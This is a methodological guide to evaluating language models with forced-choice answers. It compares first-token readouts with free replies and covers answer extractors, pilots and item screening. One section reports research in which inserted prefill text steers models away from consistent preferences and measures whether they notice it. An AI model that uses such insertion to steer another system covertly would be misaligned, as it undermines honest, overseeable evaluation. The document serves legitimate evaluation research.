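It can also help to rerun some contested items with an extra option. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which gives models policy scenarios about nuclear weapons, added "None of the above" to a sample of its items and let the models write what they would recommend instead. Human coders could match most of these recommendations to one of the original options. Of the 96 replies that still chose a listed option, 77% matched the model's most common answer in the main run. These results support the benchmark's option lists, but nearly a quarter of those 96 choices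 changed when the extra option was present, and some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs.

Even a well-matched control question differs from a contested item because it has a known answer. Only the model's free answers to the contested items can show whether the letter it is forced to choose reflects what it would say about, for example, the petrol tax.

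## Comparing the forced answer with the model's free answer

To check whether a forced letter on the petrol-tax question matches the answer the model would give freely, an evaluator collects free answers to a sample of the real items and compares each with the forced answer to the same item.

### How to run the comparison

1. Draw a random sample of the real items, with extra items from any category likely to provoke refusals.
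2. Ask the questions again without the prefill and without the instruction to reply with only a letter. Keep the system message, the listed options and the reasoning setting, and allow enough tokens for a full reply.
3. Sort each reply under one of the options, "refuses" or "no clear choice". The people who sort should not see the forced answers.
4. Pair the forced and free answers for each item and count the combinations.

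"I can't take a position on tax policy" is a refusal. A balanced reply that never settles on a side is "no clear choice", and so is a reply that mixes two options. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a mixed reply, "1. sometimes", written in response to a questionnaire in which 1 means "never or seldom" and 3 means "sometimes".

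*QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, can collect answers as option probabilities, restricted replies, or open replies that are classified in a second step. An evaluator can therefore run the same questionnaire in all three formats.

Random sampling can make the two methods disagree even when nothing is wrong. If a model writes A in 75% of its replies, a readout that records the most probable option will disagree with a quarter of them. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares ways of testing whether models misgender people, derives a minimum for this kind of disagreement from how dominant the most probable token is. The evaluator can avoid the problem by generating the free answers greedily, or can sample several answers to each question and compare proportions.

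### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose 100 of the free replies give A or B, and 90 of those match the forced answer. Each method gives A in 85 of the 100 cases.

| | Free answer A | Free answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer A | 80 | 5 |
| Forced answer B | 5 | 10 |

The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because two methods that each choose A 85% of the time will often agree by accident. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree at the rate

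$$p_e = 0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ goes from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} = 0.61$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table also shows that the readout is weak when the free answer is B, since the forced answer matched it in only 10 of 15 cases.

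One hundred items give a rough estimate of kappa. The standard error is approximately $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}\,/\,(1-p_e)$, or 0.12 here, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.38 to 0.84. With 400 items and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 0.49 to 0.72.

These figures leave out every reply that chose neither option. Suppose the full sample had 150 items, and the model refused 30 and made no clear choice on 20. The forced answer then matches the free answer on 90% of the 100 items with a clear choice, but on only 60% of all 150. An evaluator should report both percentages, along with the number of refusals and unclear replies. It is also useful to check which letters the readout recorded for the other 50 items, because there is no free answer to compare them with.

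### What the comparison found in older chat models

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the forced and free answers of six chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. They asked 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, each with its options in ten different orders. They took the most probable option letter at the first token as the forced answer, and identified the free answer with a classifier they had trained on hand-sorted replies.

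On Llama 2 7B, the forced and free answers differed 66.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% on the 70B version. Refusals were a major reason, since the 7B model refused just over half of the questions and the 70B model refused fewer than one in ten. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

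Showing the models a sample answer often made the first-token readout less reliable. When the prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C", the first-token readout for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. In a survey, an evaluator could easily mistake this bias toward C for an opinion.

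Wang, Ma and colleagues also ran the models on MMLU. The table gives percentages for five of them.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Mistral 7B's accuracy is almost the same under both methods, although they disagree on one question in ten. Similar totals can hide such disagreements, so the answers have to be compared item by item. Totals can also hide refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, but the first-token readout still produced a score for it.

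The sequel, *Look at the Text*, tested how well each kind of answer survived small changes to the question. Wang, Hu and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured how much the answers varied using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P(A_i)\log_2 P(A_i)$$

Here $P(A_i)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $A_i$. The entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers.

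| Model | Mismatch | Typos, first token | Typos, written | Reordering, first token | Reordering, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were more stable on the three models with a large mismatch but not on Mistral, which usually started with a letter. The scored position was part of the problem, because Gemma tended to open by repeating "Answer:" and the Llama models opened with a space token. Reading a later token helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

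However, stable answers are not always better, because a model that refuses the same question ten times is also perfectly consistent. On the opinion questions in *My Answer is C*, Llama 2 7B's written answers varied much less than its first-token answers (entropy of 0.41 versus 1.19 under the loosest instruction), but the model refused about half of the questions.

### What newer work adds

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with eight chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of them newer than Llama 2. Four people read replies to 1,000 questions from a corrected version of MMLU and recorded which option, if any, the model chose in each reply. The table gives Cohen's kappa between these human readings and the answers obtained by other methods. xFinder-Llama is a language model trained to extract answers from replies.

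| Method | No format instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.75 | – | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pattern matching | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xFinder-Llama | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Another human reader | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first row compares forced and free answers. With no format instruction, the two disagreed substantially (kappa 0.75). When the prompt asked for a reply such as "Answer: C", kappa rose to 0.94. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that first-token and written letters matched perfectly on Qwen3 models. On questions with a correct answer, much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from formatting, which an evaluator can fix.

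Some of that agreement comes from restricting both answers in the same way. A reply that has to read "Answer: C" isn't really free and leaves less room for reasoning. On science and mathematics questions, the models scored 46.1% when they could write freely and 43.6% in the fixed format, based on the answers xFinder extracted. High agreement under a format instruction shows that the readout records the letter the model would write under that instruction, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without it.

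An evaluator can also remove the options if each question has a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) had models answer in their own words and asked another language model whether each reply matched the reference. On two difficult question sets, recent models used as graders, even small ones, agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores aligned poorly with human grading. This method can't replace a survey's option list, because opinions have no reference answer.

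The evidence on values is more worrying but harder to interpret. *GYROval* reports a result from STONIC, a study of how the form of a question affects the values that models express. Across 14 comparisons, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. The questionnaire and the situations differ in content as well as in answer format, so forced choice may not fully explain the low correlation. *GYROval* cites the result to support using only one format, which avoids combining incompatible scores but doesn't establish which format, if either, measures the model's values.

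### Errors in reading the free answers

Free answers are an imperfect standard because a person or a program has to interpret them. If an extractor misreads 5% of replies, a forced readout that agrees with every free answer will appear to agree with about 95% of them.

Pattern matching can fail to find an answer in a model's reply. In Molfese and colleagues' tests, this happened in an average of 5.5% of replies when the prompt left the format open and 8.2% when the models reasoned step by step, but only 0.6% when the prompt fixed the format.

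Language models that extract answers have the opposite fault. xFinder often returned a letter for replies in which human readers had found no valid answer. In one such reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose conclusion contradicts their reasoning and 1,000 that argue for several answers. xFinder-Llama marked only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. Whether the first figure shows a fault is debatable, since a reply that ends in "B" does in one sense choose B. The evaluator needs a written rule for such cases before anyone starts sorting replies.

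The extractor may even answer the question itself. In one test, xFinder-Llama assigned a letter to 58.9% of ambiguous replies that settled on no option. Those letters were the correct answer to the original question 68.2% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. On a survey item, an extractor that does this might replace the model's hedged reply with its own answer.

Different extractors worked best in different studies. On the opinion questions in *My Answer is C*, simple string matching was right 55% of the time, while a language model fine-tuned on about 1,000 hand-sorted replies was right 99% of the time, and 96% with only 80 training examples. Yet Stroligo and colleagues found that matching the words of each option against the reply worked better overall than any of their fine-tuned classifiers. The training data probably explain much of the difference. *My Answer is C*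 used real replies from nearly all the models being tested, whereas Stroligo and colleagues trained mostly on sentences generated from templates.

An extractor can also have high overall accuracy while missing every refusal. In one of Stroligo and colleagues' test sets, only 3% of the replies chose no option, so an extractor that never used the "none" label could still score 97%. Several of their classifiers missed every such reply in two of the three test sets. The researchers also discarded the replies on which their annotators disagreed, fewer than 10%, which may have made the test easier than real use.

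A comparison sample of 100 or 200 replies is small enough to sort by hand, and two people can sort the same replies to see how often they disagree. If the evaluator needs thousands of free answers, they can use the hand-sorted sample to test the extractor, measuring its error rate separately for refusals and unclear replies.

### Checking the computed probabilities against sampled replies

Sampling replies to the unchanged forced-choice prompt is instead a way to check the code that computes the probabilities. The frequency of each answer in the samples should match its computed probability, apart from sampling error.

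*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* did this for one model, Qwen3-0.6B, and one prompt, which asked for a random number from 1 to 30. Out of 5,000 sampled replies, a share of 0.144 were valid numbers, compared with a computed 0.150. The standard error of the sampled share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.150 \times 0.850}{5000}} = 0.005$$

so a gap of 0.006 is well within what chance would produce. Both methods also found the same favourite number, 15.

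The samples used a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable, so the computed figures had to include the same adjustment at every token. Without it, the two results will differ even if the rest of the code is correct.

Five hundred replies are usually enough to find serious bugs. The standard error is about 0.016, so a missing spelling that holds a tenth of the probability would be obvious. But this check can't show whether the forced answer is meaningful. In this case, about 85% of the replies were not a bare valid number, and the computed probabilities correctly reflected that.

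### How a prefill can change the answer

*Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares ways of getting survey answers from models, suggests that starting the reply with fixed text might help when the first token doesn't match the written reply. But the model continues from that text, so even an opening that favours neither option can change the answer.

Without a prefill, an answer's probability is an average over all the ways the reply might open, just as the probability of a reasoning model's answer is an average over the reasoning it might write. A prefill replaces this average with the answer's probability after one specific opening. In an invented example, a model can open its reply to the petrol-tax question in three ways.

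| Opening | How often | Then raises the tax | Then lowers the tax | Then makes no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My answer is" | 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| "This depends on" | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| "I don't take sides" | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a prefill, the model supports raising the tax in $0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 20\%$ of its replies, supports lowering it in another 20%, and makes no choice in 60%. With the prefill "My answer is", 80% of its answers support raising the tax. The prefill is neutral and the readout is accurate, but the 80% figure describes only the replies that would have opened with a direct answer even without the prefill.

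Forcing a model to start with an unusual opening doesn't always make it less accurate. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced models to start their solutions to school maths problems with openings they would rarely choose. Gemma4-31B-it was right about equally often with each of its 20 most probable first tokens, but its base version did worse as the openings became less probable. A single-letter answer to a contested question differs from a maths solution because the model has no later sentences in which to recover from the opening and no single correct answer to reach.

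An evaluator can check for this effect by letting some of the prefilled replies continue past the letter. If the model writes "A" and then explains that it doesn't hold a view, scoring only the letter would miss a refusal.

### Models that notice or resist inserted text

A model may also treat a prefill as something it didn't write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with questions about harmless preferences, such as "indie games or blockbuster games?" They generated 1,527 questions with seven paraphrases each and kept only those where a model made the same choice all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

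They then inserted text that argued either for the model's usual choice or against it. The text could be the start of a reasoning passage, the first 15 to 30 words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by a request for a final answer. They measured two outcomes:

- Detection: when asked afterwards, the model answered that some of its earlier text was not its own.
- Resistance: the model's final position departed from the one that the inserted text argued for. GPT-5 judged this.

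When inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never flagged its own unaltered text. Most of the other seven models also had false positive rates at or near zero, although Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 7.9% of its own reasoning passages as inserted. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected an insertion.

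The detection question is itself a forced choice between "me" and "not me", and the result depends heavily on how the evaluator asks it. With more explicit prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning passages. Warning models about possible insertions before they replied also increased detection, but it made them answer "not me" more often about text they had written.

Detecting the inserted text was largely separate from resisting it, with a correlation of only 0.08 across all models and conditions. When the inserted text was the opening of the answer, Opus 4.5 detected it but went along with it 28% of the time, and resisted it without detecting it 12% of the time. Its detection rate was never above about 35%, so it both detected and resisted the text in at most about 7% of cases. It therefore resisted in at most about 19% of cases overall, and on the remaining questions, roughly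 four out of five or more, it ended up supporting an option that it had rejected seven times out of seven.

Detection and resistance depended on different features of the inserted text. When another model rewrote the text in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose by a factor of 4.7, but resistance hardly changed. Text that opposed the model's preference raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 32 compared with text that supported it, but had a much smaller effect on detection. Asking a model whether it noticed a prefill is therefore a poor way to find out whether the prefill affected its answer.

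These rates don't apply directly to a neutral prefill such as "The answer is (". Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used text that takes a side and runs for several lines, so the model has a position to adopt or reject and an unfamiliar style has room to show. A short stem has neither feature, so both effects are probably weaker, though the study didn't measure this. The results show how easily a prefill that favours an option can override a consistent preference. Because the eight models reacted so differently, evaluators also have reason to compare prefilled and free answers again whenever the model changes.

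### Which answer counts

Hedging in a free answer can conceal a leaning that matters once the model has to act, so when the forced and free answers differ, the free one isn't necessarily the model's real view. For example, a model might write two balanced paragraphs about the petrol tax, but it would still have to enter a single rate if someone asked it to draft a budget. Its forced answer may predict that rate better than the paragraphs do.

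The preference questions about games and drinks offer some support for this view. Each question had seven paraphrases, all worded to make the model choose, with phrases such as "If you had to choose". Opus 4.5 made the same choice all seven times on 43% of the questions. A model that picked at random would do so on $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or 1.6%. However, the sample paraphrases in the study all list the options in the same order, so part of this consistency could come from a tendency to choose the first option. Repeating the questions with the order swapped would show how large that part is.

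Conversely, the format may create an opinion the model would never express. GYROval describes a spot check in CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values, in which five out of six free replies from GPT-4 favoured neither side. A forced choice would have put all six on one side or the other. GYROval also cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who corrected for the order and labels of the options and found that models' survey answers moved towards uniformly random. If an apparent opinion largely disappears after that correction, it came mostly from the format.

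Other studies that GYROval reviews had mixed results. Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions, while Kabir and colleagues found that cultural differences became stronger without a fixed list of answers. A forced format can therefore exaggerate a leaning, understate it or leave it unchanged, and an evaluator can't assume which.

Some researchers collect both kinds of answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in models, uses a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" because the results are easy to compare across conditions. It also collects open-text replies because a model may tend to agree with any statement it is given, and because open text is closer to how people use assistants.

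Letting a model reason can change even its forced answers. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the preference survey by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, such as a charity that saves 10 lives, then 20, then 50 (an invented example). They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. The table shows how often all seven versions met this standard.

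| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure, but the differences are still too large to treat the two settings as interchangeable. Ajayi and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt along with the reasoning setting, so some of the improvement may come from the wording. The greater coherence of the answers with reasoning makes them a better guide to what the model will choose in similar cases, though it doesn't prove that they are the model's true preferences.

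The evaluator should choose between the forced and free answers based on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what users will read, the evaluator should use the free answers, count refusals and hedges as results, and give the model the same reasoning setting that users have. If the claim is about what a model picks when it has to pick, the evaluator should use the forced answer, provided that it stays the same when the options are reordered.

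A claim that the model has a hidden leaning is harder to support, because the forced answer has to predict something else the model does, such as its choices in a task where it can't hedge. GYROval cites a study by Kovač and colleagues in which models' expressed values correlated at below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task, so an evaluator can't assume that a forced answer predicts behaviour.

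In the invented petrol-tax example, the model favours a higher tax in 80% of forced answers. It takes a side in only 40% of its free replies, and those are evenly split. Both results are correct, but anyone who wants to know what the model tells the public about petrol tax needs the second.

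## Running a pilot before the full evaluation

An evaluation with four models, two prompts and three conditions has 24 combinations, and the readout can fail on any of them. Researchers use a pilot to check tokens, option mass, controls, option order and free answers for each combination while the setup is still easy to change.

Official guidance is still developing, so the sizes and thresholds below are reasonable starting points rather than an official standard. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark tests. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's guide for third-party evaluators, builds on that draft.

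### From one prompt to a hundred items

The easiest check is to print one rendered prompt, with its special tokens visible, and read it from start to finish. This can reveal a doubled start token, a reply that the template has already closed, an unfilled placeholder, or a quoted instruction that conflicts with the real one, but it can't show what the model will write.

In the pilot, the evaluator runs about ten items, prints the 20 most probable next tokens for each, and lets the model continue for a sentence or two. Ten items are enough to expose a fault that affects nearly every prompt, such as scoring the answer letter without its leading space. It helps to choose the items by hand and include the longest, the shortest and the most sensitive. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on decision shortcuts under uncertainty, chose its ten pilot items this way to cover the range of cases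 it expected and stress-test its method.

A ten-item pilot will often miss a fault that affects only some prompts. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting test, the option mass after the prefill was below 0.5 on 7 of 64 items for Mistral-7B and on 2 of 64 for Qwen3-4B. A random sample of ten items would miss all seven of Mistral's failures 29% of the time and both of Qwen's 71% of the time.

The pilot needs 50 to 100 randomly drawn items for every combination. With 64 items, a fault that affects 5% of prompts has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. Estimated rates are still rough at this size. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 items and 4 with 100. For 24 combinations, running 80 items in both orders requires 3,840 single-token readouts, which takes little compute for most models.

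Smaller pilots can test whether the software runs. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages and culture, ran five samples for each of 30 pairs of task and model before its full set of more than 825. It also compared the best and worst model on each task using Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. With five samples per model, the p-value is below 0.05 only if the two scores differ by at least four out of five, so a pilot of this size gives almost no evidence about which model is better.

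A person has to read some of the pilot's outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which covers evaluations of AI agents, requires a log of a person or a frontier model completing at least one sample from each category of task, and a manual check of a frontier model's run. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide to testing AI products, suggests spending half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. It also advises annotating at least 30 outputs before letting an AI agent suggest problems, because early suggestions can bias the reviewer's judgement.

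### Why pooled results hide a broken combination

Suppose 11 of 12 combinations have a valid-first-token rate of 99% and the last has a rate of zero. The pooled rate is 91%, which would meet a 90% threshold.

The same thing happens with less extreme faults. In Guo and colleagues' main comparison of seven models, 14 of the 448 items (3%) were below the floor after the prefill, but the rate for Mistral alone was 11%.

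The evaluator also can't tell from a pooled figure what to repair. A language model wrote Guo and colleagues' two alternative forecasting prompts from a description of the task. Without a prefill, three of eight models had a median option mass below the floor with each prompt. Mistral and Falcon failed with both because of the missing space. With one prompt, Phi-3 also failed, because its options shared a first token. With the other, SmolLM2 also failed. Its most probable token was a permitted answer on 56 of 64 items, but its option mass didn't reach 0.5 on any of them.

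### An invented pilot

The models and numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know which side two models, Cedar and Birch, take when users ask them about public policy. A short prompt describes two opposing policies in a sentence each, and a long prompt adds a paragraph of background on each. Both prompts ask the model to answer A or B, without prefilling any of its response.

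The pilot has 80 pairs of policies and 40 control questions for each combination, all in both orders. Before running it, the evaluator writes down four rules for a pass:

- The option mass is at least 0.90 in both orders on at least 76 pairs.
- The model answers at least 38 controls correctly in both orders.
- It chooses the same policy in both orders on at least 64 pairs.
- Its forced answer matches its free answer on at least 60 pairs, with refusals and unclear replies counted as mismatches.

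The valid-first-token rate needs no separate rule here, since when two letters have an option mass of 0.90, one of them must be the most probable token. The rate is still worth recording, because an item with high option mass and "I" as its most probable token would indicate a bug in the code.

| Combination | Median option mass | Pairs with enough mass | Valid-first-token rate | Controls passed | Same choice in both orders | Matches free answer |
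|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, short | 0.998 | 80 | 100% | 40 | 73 | 68 |
| Cedar, long | 0.996 | 79 | 100% | 40 | 69 | 66 |
| Birch, short, first attempt | 0.00003 | 0 | 0% | 38 | 68 | 63 |
| Birch, short, after token fix | 0.991 | 78 | 99% | 40 | 71 | 67 |
| Birch, long, after token fix | 0.974 | 77 | 99% | 39 | 45 | 42 |

Cedar passes with both prompts. Birch's first attempt with the short prompt passes every rule except the one on option mass, which it fails completely. The evaluator had printed the next-token lists only for Cedar. Birch's lists show nearly all the probability on "A" and "B" with a space in front, but the code scored the bare letters. The wrong tokens still ranked the options fairly well, so the controls didn't expose the fault. The evaluator corrects the tokens for Birch and rescores every item. If the pilot saved the full next-token distributions, rescoring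 takes no new model runs.

Birch with the long prompt has the right tokens, a high option mass and 39 correct controls, but it changes its choice on 35 of the 80 pairs when the order changes. On 33 of those, it picks whichever policy comes first. Averaging the two orders would cancel much of this bias toward the first policy in an overall percentage, but it wouldn't fix the mismatch between forced and free answers. They agree on only 42 pairs, which matters because the evaluator's claim is about what Birch tells users. There is no faulty token to fix, so the evaluator drops this combination of model and prompt. The evaluator could try a third prompt, but would need to pilot it on new pairs.

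Dropping it also means that the evaluator can compare the two models only with the short prompt, because averaging Cedar's results over both prompts would mix a difference between models with a difference between prompts. The evaluator can still report Cedar's results with the long prompt separately.

Pooling the four final combinations would have hidden all this, because the pooled results pass every rule. The choice is the same in both orders on 258 of 320 pairs (256 required) and matches the free answer on 243 (240 required). The pooled results pass the other two rules easily.

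### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Suppose Cedar favours higher public spending on 62% of pairs with the short prompt and 48% with the long one. Both prompts passed, so both results count. An evaluator could easily think of a reason to trust whichever result was closer to what they had expected.

Picking the prompt with the most striking result exaggerates that result, even if the evaluator didn't expect a particular outcome. If the results from five valid prompts vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest will be about 6 points above that average. The evaluator should therefore keep every prompt that passes and report the spread. The pilot script can print every column of the table above without showing which policies won, so nobody needs to see the results while choosing prompts.

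*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, recommends committing to the hypotheses, methods and decision rules after developing the evaluation but before running it. It also recommends reporting which checks confirmed that the items, code and metrics were ready, and whether anyone wrote down the expected results.

Software can enforce such a commitment. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code changes proposed by AI agents and by people, first tried its whole analysis on 60 software repositories. The full run could start only after the pilot had passed several checks, including an independent validation and a second implementation of every statistical model. The last check recorded a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each important file, and later stages would not run if a file had changed. The study treats the pilot's estimates as tests of its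 instruments, not as findings. The plan was still not independent of all earlier data, because the researchers had seen estimates from a previous round before they froze it. They disclose this, and also that they added some analyses after seeing the full results.

hamel.dev warns that a detailed rubric written before anyone has read examples can make reviewers overlook problems it doesn't mention, and that their idea of a good answer changes as they read. This is a reasonable objection to fixing everything in advance, so the evaluator can read the items in the ten-item check before writing the rules, and then apply the rules to other items.

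A rule may still work poorly in practice. *Free Energy Heuristics* judged the evidence on one of its pilot criteria inconclusive and decided to reformulate the criterion before the full run. It kept the pilot exploratory and reserved its main hypothesis test for the full data. An evaluator who changes a rule after a pilot should test the new version in a second pilot with new items.

A rule fixed in advance can exclude a result that looks attractive but is misleading. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* measured how evenly models choose random numbers, and the base version of Mistral-7B was the most even for numbers up to 30. But it put only 2.7% of its probability on valid numbers, so the paper's preset minimum of 10% excluded it.

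### Screening the items and the models

Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) describe this process in unusual detail in *The Quine Test*, including what went wrong. They tested whether a model's written description of itself allows another model to reproduce its choices, so they needed forced-choice questions that models answer consistently.

They wrote 200 candidate items in eight categories and put each to six models, six times per model, in both option orders. Before inspecting the answers, they decided to keep an item only if at least 90% of the replies to it contained a valid choice and the preferred option stayed the same when the order changed. Among those items, they gave priority to the ones that best separated the models, up to a limit in each category.

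They kept 110 items and rejected 90. All 90 failed the check for option order and none failed the check for valid replies, so a screen that checked only the format would have kept every item.

The order rule was stricter than the researchers intended. They meant to keep items that were stable on at least two-thirds of the models, or four out of six, but their code required five. Forty of the 90 rejected items were stable on exactly four. Under the intended rule and the category limits, the final set would have had 144 items and left out six of the 110. Typing the threshold as 0.67, for example, is an easy way to make this error, because four out of six is 0.6667. Testing the rule on a few made-up items exactly at the boundary would catch it.

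Babu and colleagues found the error after selecting the items. They kept the 110 items and reported the mistake. That was better than switching to whichever set gave clearer results without saying so, although they could also have repeated the main analysis with the intended set.

The screen also removed all but two of the questions of taste, which the researchers had included as a control to measure background noise because they expected no differences between models on them. A model with no preference between two options is more likely to change its answer when the options swap places, so a stability rule tends to remove the items that such a control needs. Controls should therefore skip the screen. The rule also limits the main result to choices that are stable on most of the screening models, so the result does not cover preferences in general.

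The evaluator should also collect new answers for the main run, because items that passed screening partly by luck will look more stable in the screening answers than they really are. For six of the models, Babu and colleagues reused the screening answers and scored everything else against them.

Before this, they screened 20 models in 22 configurations on 40 pilot items. A configuration passed if at least 95% of calls gave a valid reply, at least 70% of items had the same majority choice in both orders, and its decisiveness was at least 0.30. They define decisiveness as the average of $2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the share of replies that choose a given option, so an even split scores 0 and a unanimous choice scores 1.

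| Configuration | Valid replies | Same choice in both orders | Decisiveness | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.850 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.725 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | 0.738 | 0.763 | 0.795 | No |
| Mistral Small 3.2, through an API | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.700 | Yes |
| Mistral Small 3.2, run locally | 1.000 | 0.675 | 0.658 | No |
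| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 0.567 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.225 | 0.230 | No |

Nine of the 22 configurations failed, and six of those gave a valid letter at least 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B almost always answered in the right format, but its choice depended on the option order for more than three-quarters of the items.

The local version of Mistral Small 3.2 missed the order rule by one item, with 27 out of 40 when it needed 28. Babu and colleagues used it anyway because it agreed closely with the API version, and they disclosed the exception. The exception was harmless, but 40 items are too few to judge a model reliably near a threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 70% would fall short about four times in ten. It is better to decide in advance how to handle near misses, for example by running another 80 items for any combination within 5 points of a threshold.

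### Testing the code that analyses the answers

A bug in the analysis can produce wrong results even when every readout is correct. To check for bugs, the evaluator can run the analysis on data whose correct result is known.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* did this with two random number generators, one of them built for cryptography. Its main measure is the total variation distance between a model's distribution and an even one:

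$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

This is zero if all $N$ numbers are equally likely and $1 - 1/N$ if one number has all the probability. The generators scored 0.0040 and 0.0087 after 200,000 draws. Random counts are never perfectly even, and by my calculation this alone would produce scores of about 0.005 with 30 numbers and 0.009 with 100, so both scores are about as small as they should be.

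Code that returned a number near zero for any input would also pass the test with the random number generator. To rule that out, run the code on a second source that always gives 17, which should score 0.967 on the numbers from 1 to 30. Neither source produces tokens, so checking how the code handles tokens and the model's probabilities requires the comparison with sampled replies.

For a preference survey, the evaluator can simulate a model with a known preference and a known position bias, write its answers in the same file format as the real ones, and check that the analysis recovers the preference and the bias. If the simulated model always chooses A, the analysis should show no preference that persists when the options are reordered.

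### When two machines disagree

The same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware or software, mainly because computers round numbers differently. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared an Nvidia graphics card with a Mac, which also stored numbers in a different 16-bit format. The most probable number was the same in 3,575 of the 3,715 conditions that ran on both (96.2%), and the median distance between the two distributions was 0.017.

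Most of the disagreement came from near ties. If two numbers have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4000, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. When the software always took the most probable token, the stacks agreed in 117 of 125 conditions, usually exactly. Where they differed, the answer could change completely. In a forced-choice survey, this mainly affects items on which the model has almost no preference.

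Sampling settings can magnify the difference. One common setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then discards the rest. For Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7, the most probable number had a probability of 0.579 on one stack and 0.581 on the other. With top-p at 0.95, these became 0.799 and 0.683, because the two stacks kept slightly different sets of tokens. An evaluator who wants probabilities should read them before any such cut.

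The 96.2% figure also covers only conditions that gave valid probabilities on both stacks, so it leaves out the worst failures, including the three Gemma 3 models that returned zeros on the Mac. A comparison of stacks should report how many conditions failed on one stack as well as the agreement among the rest.

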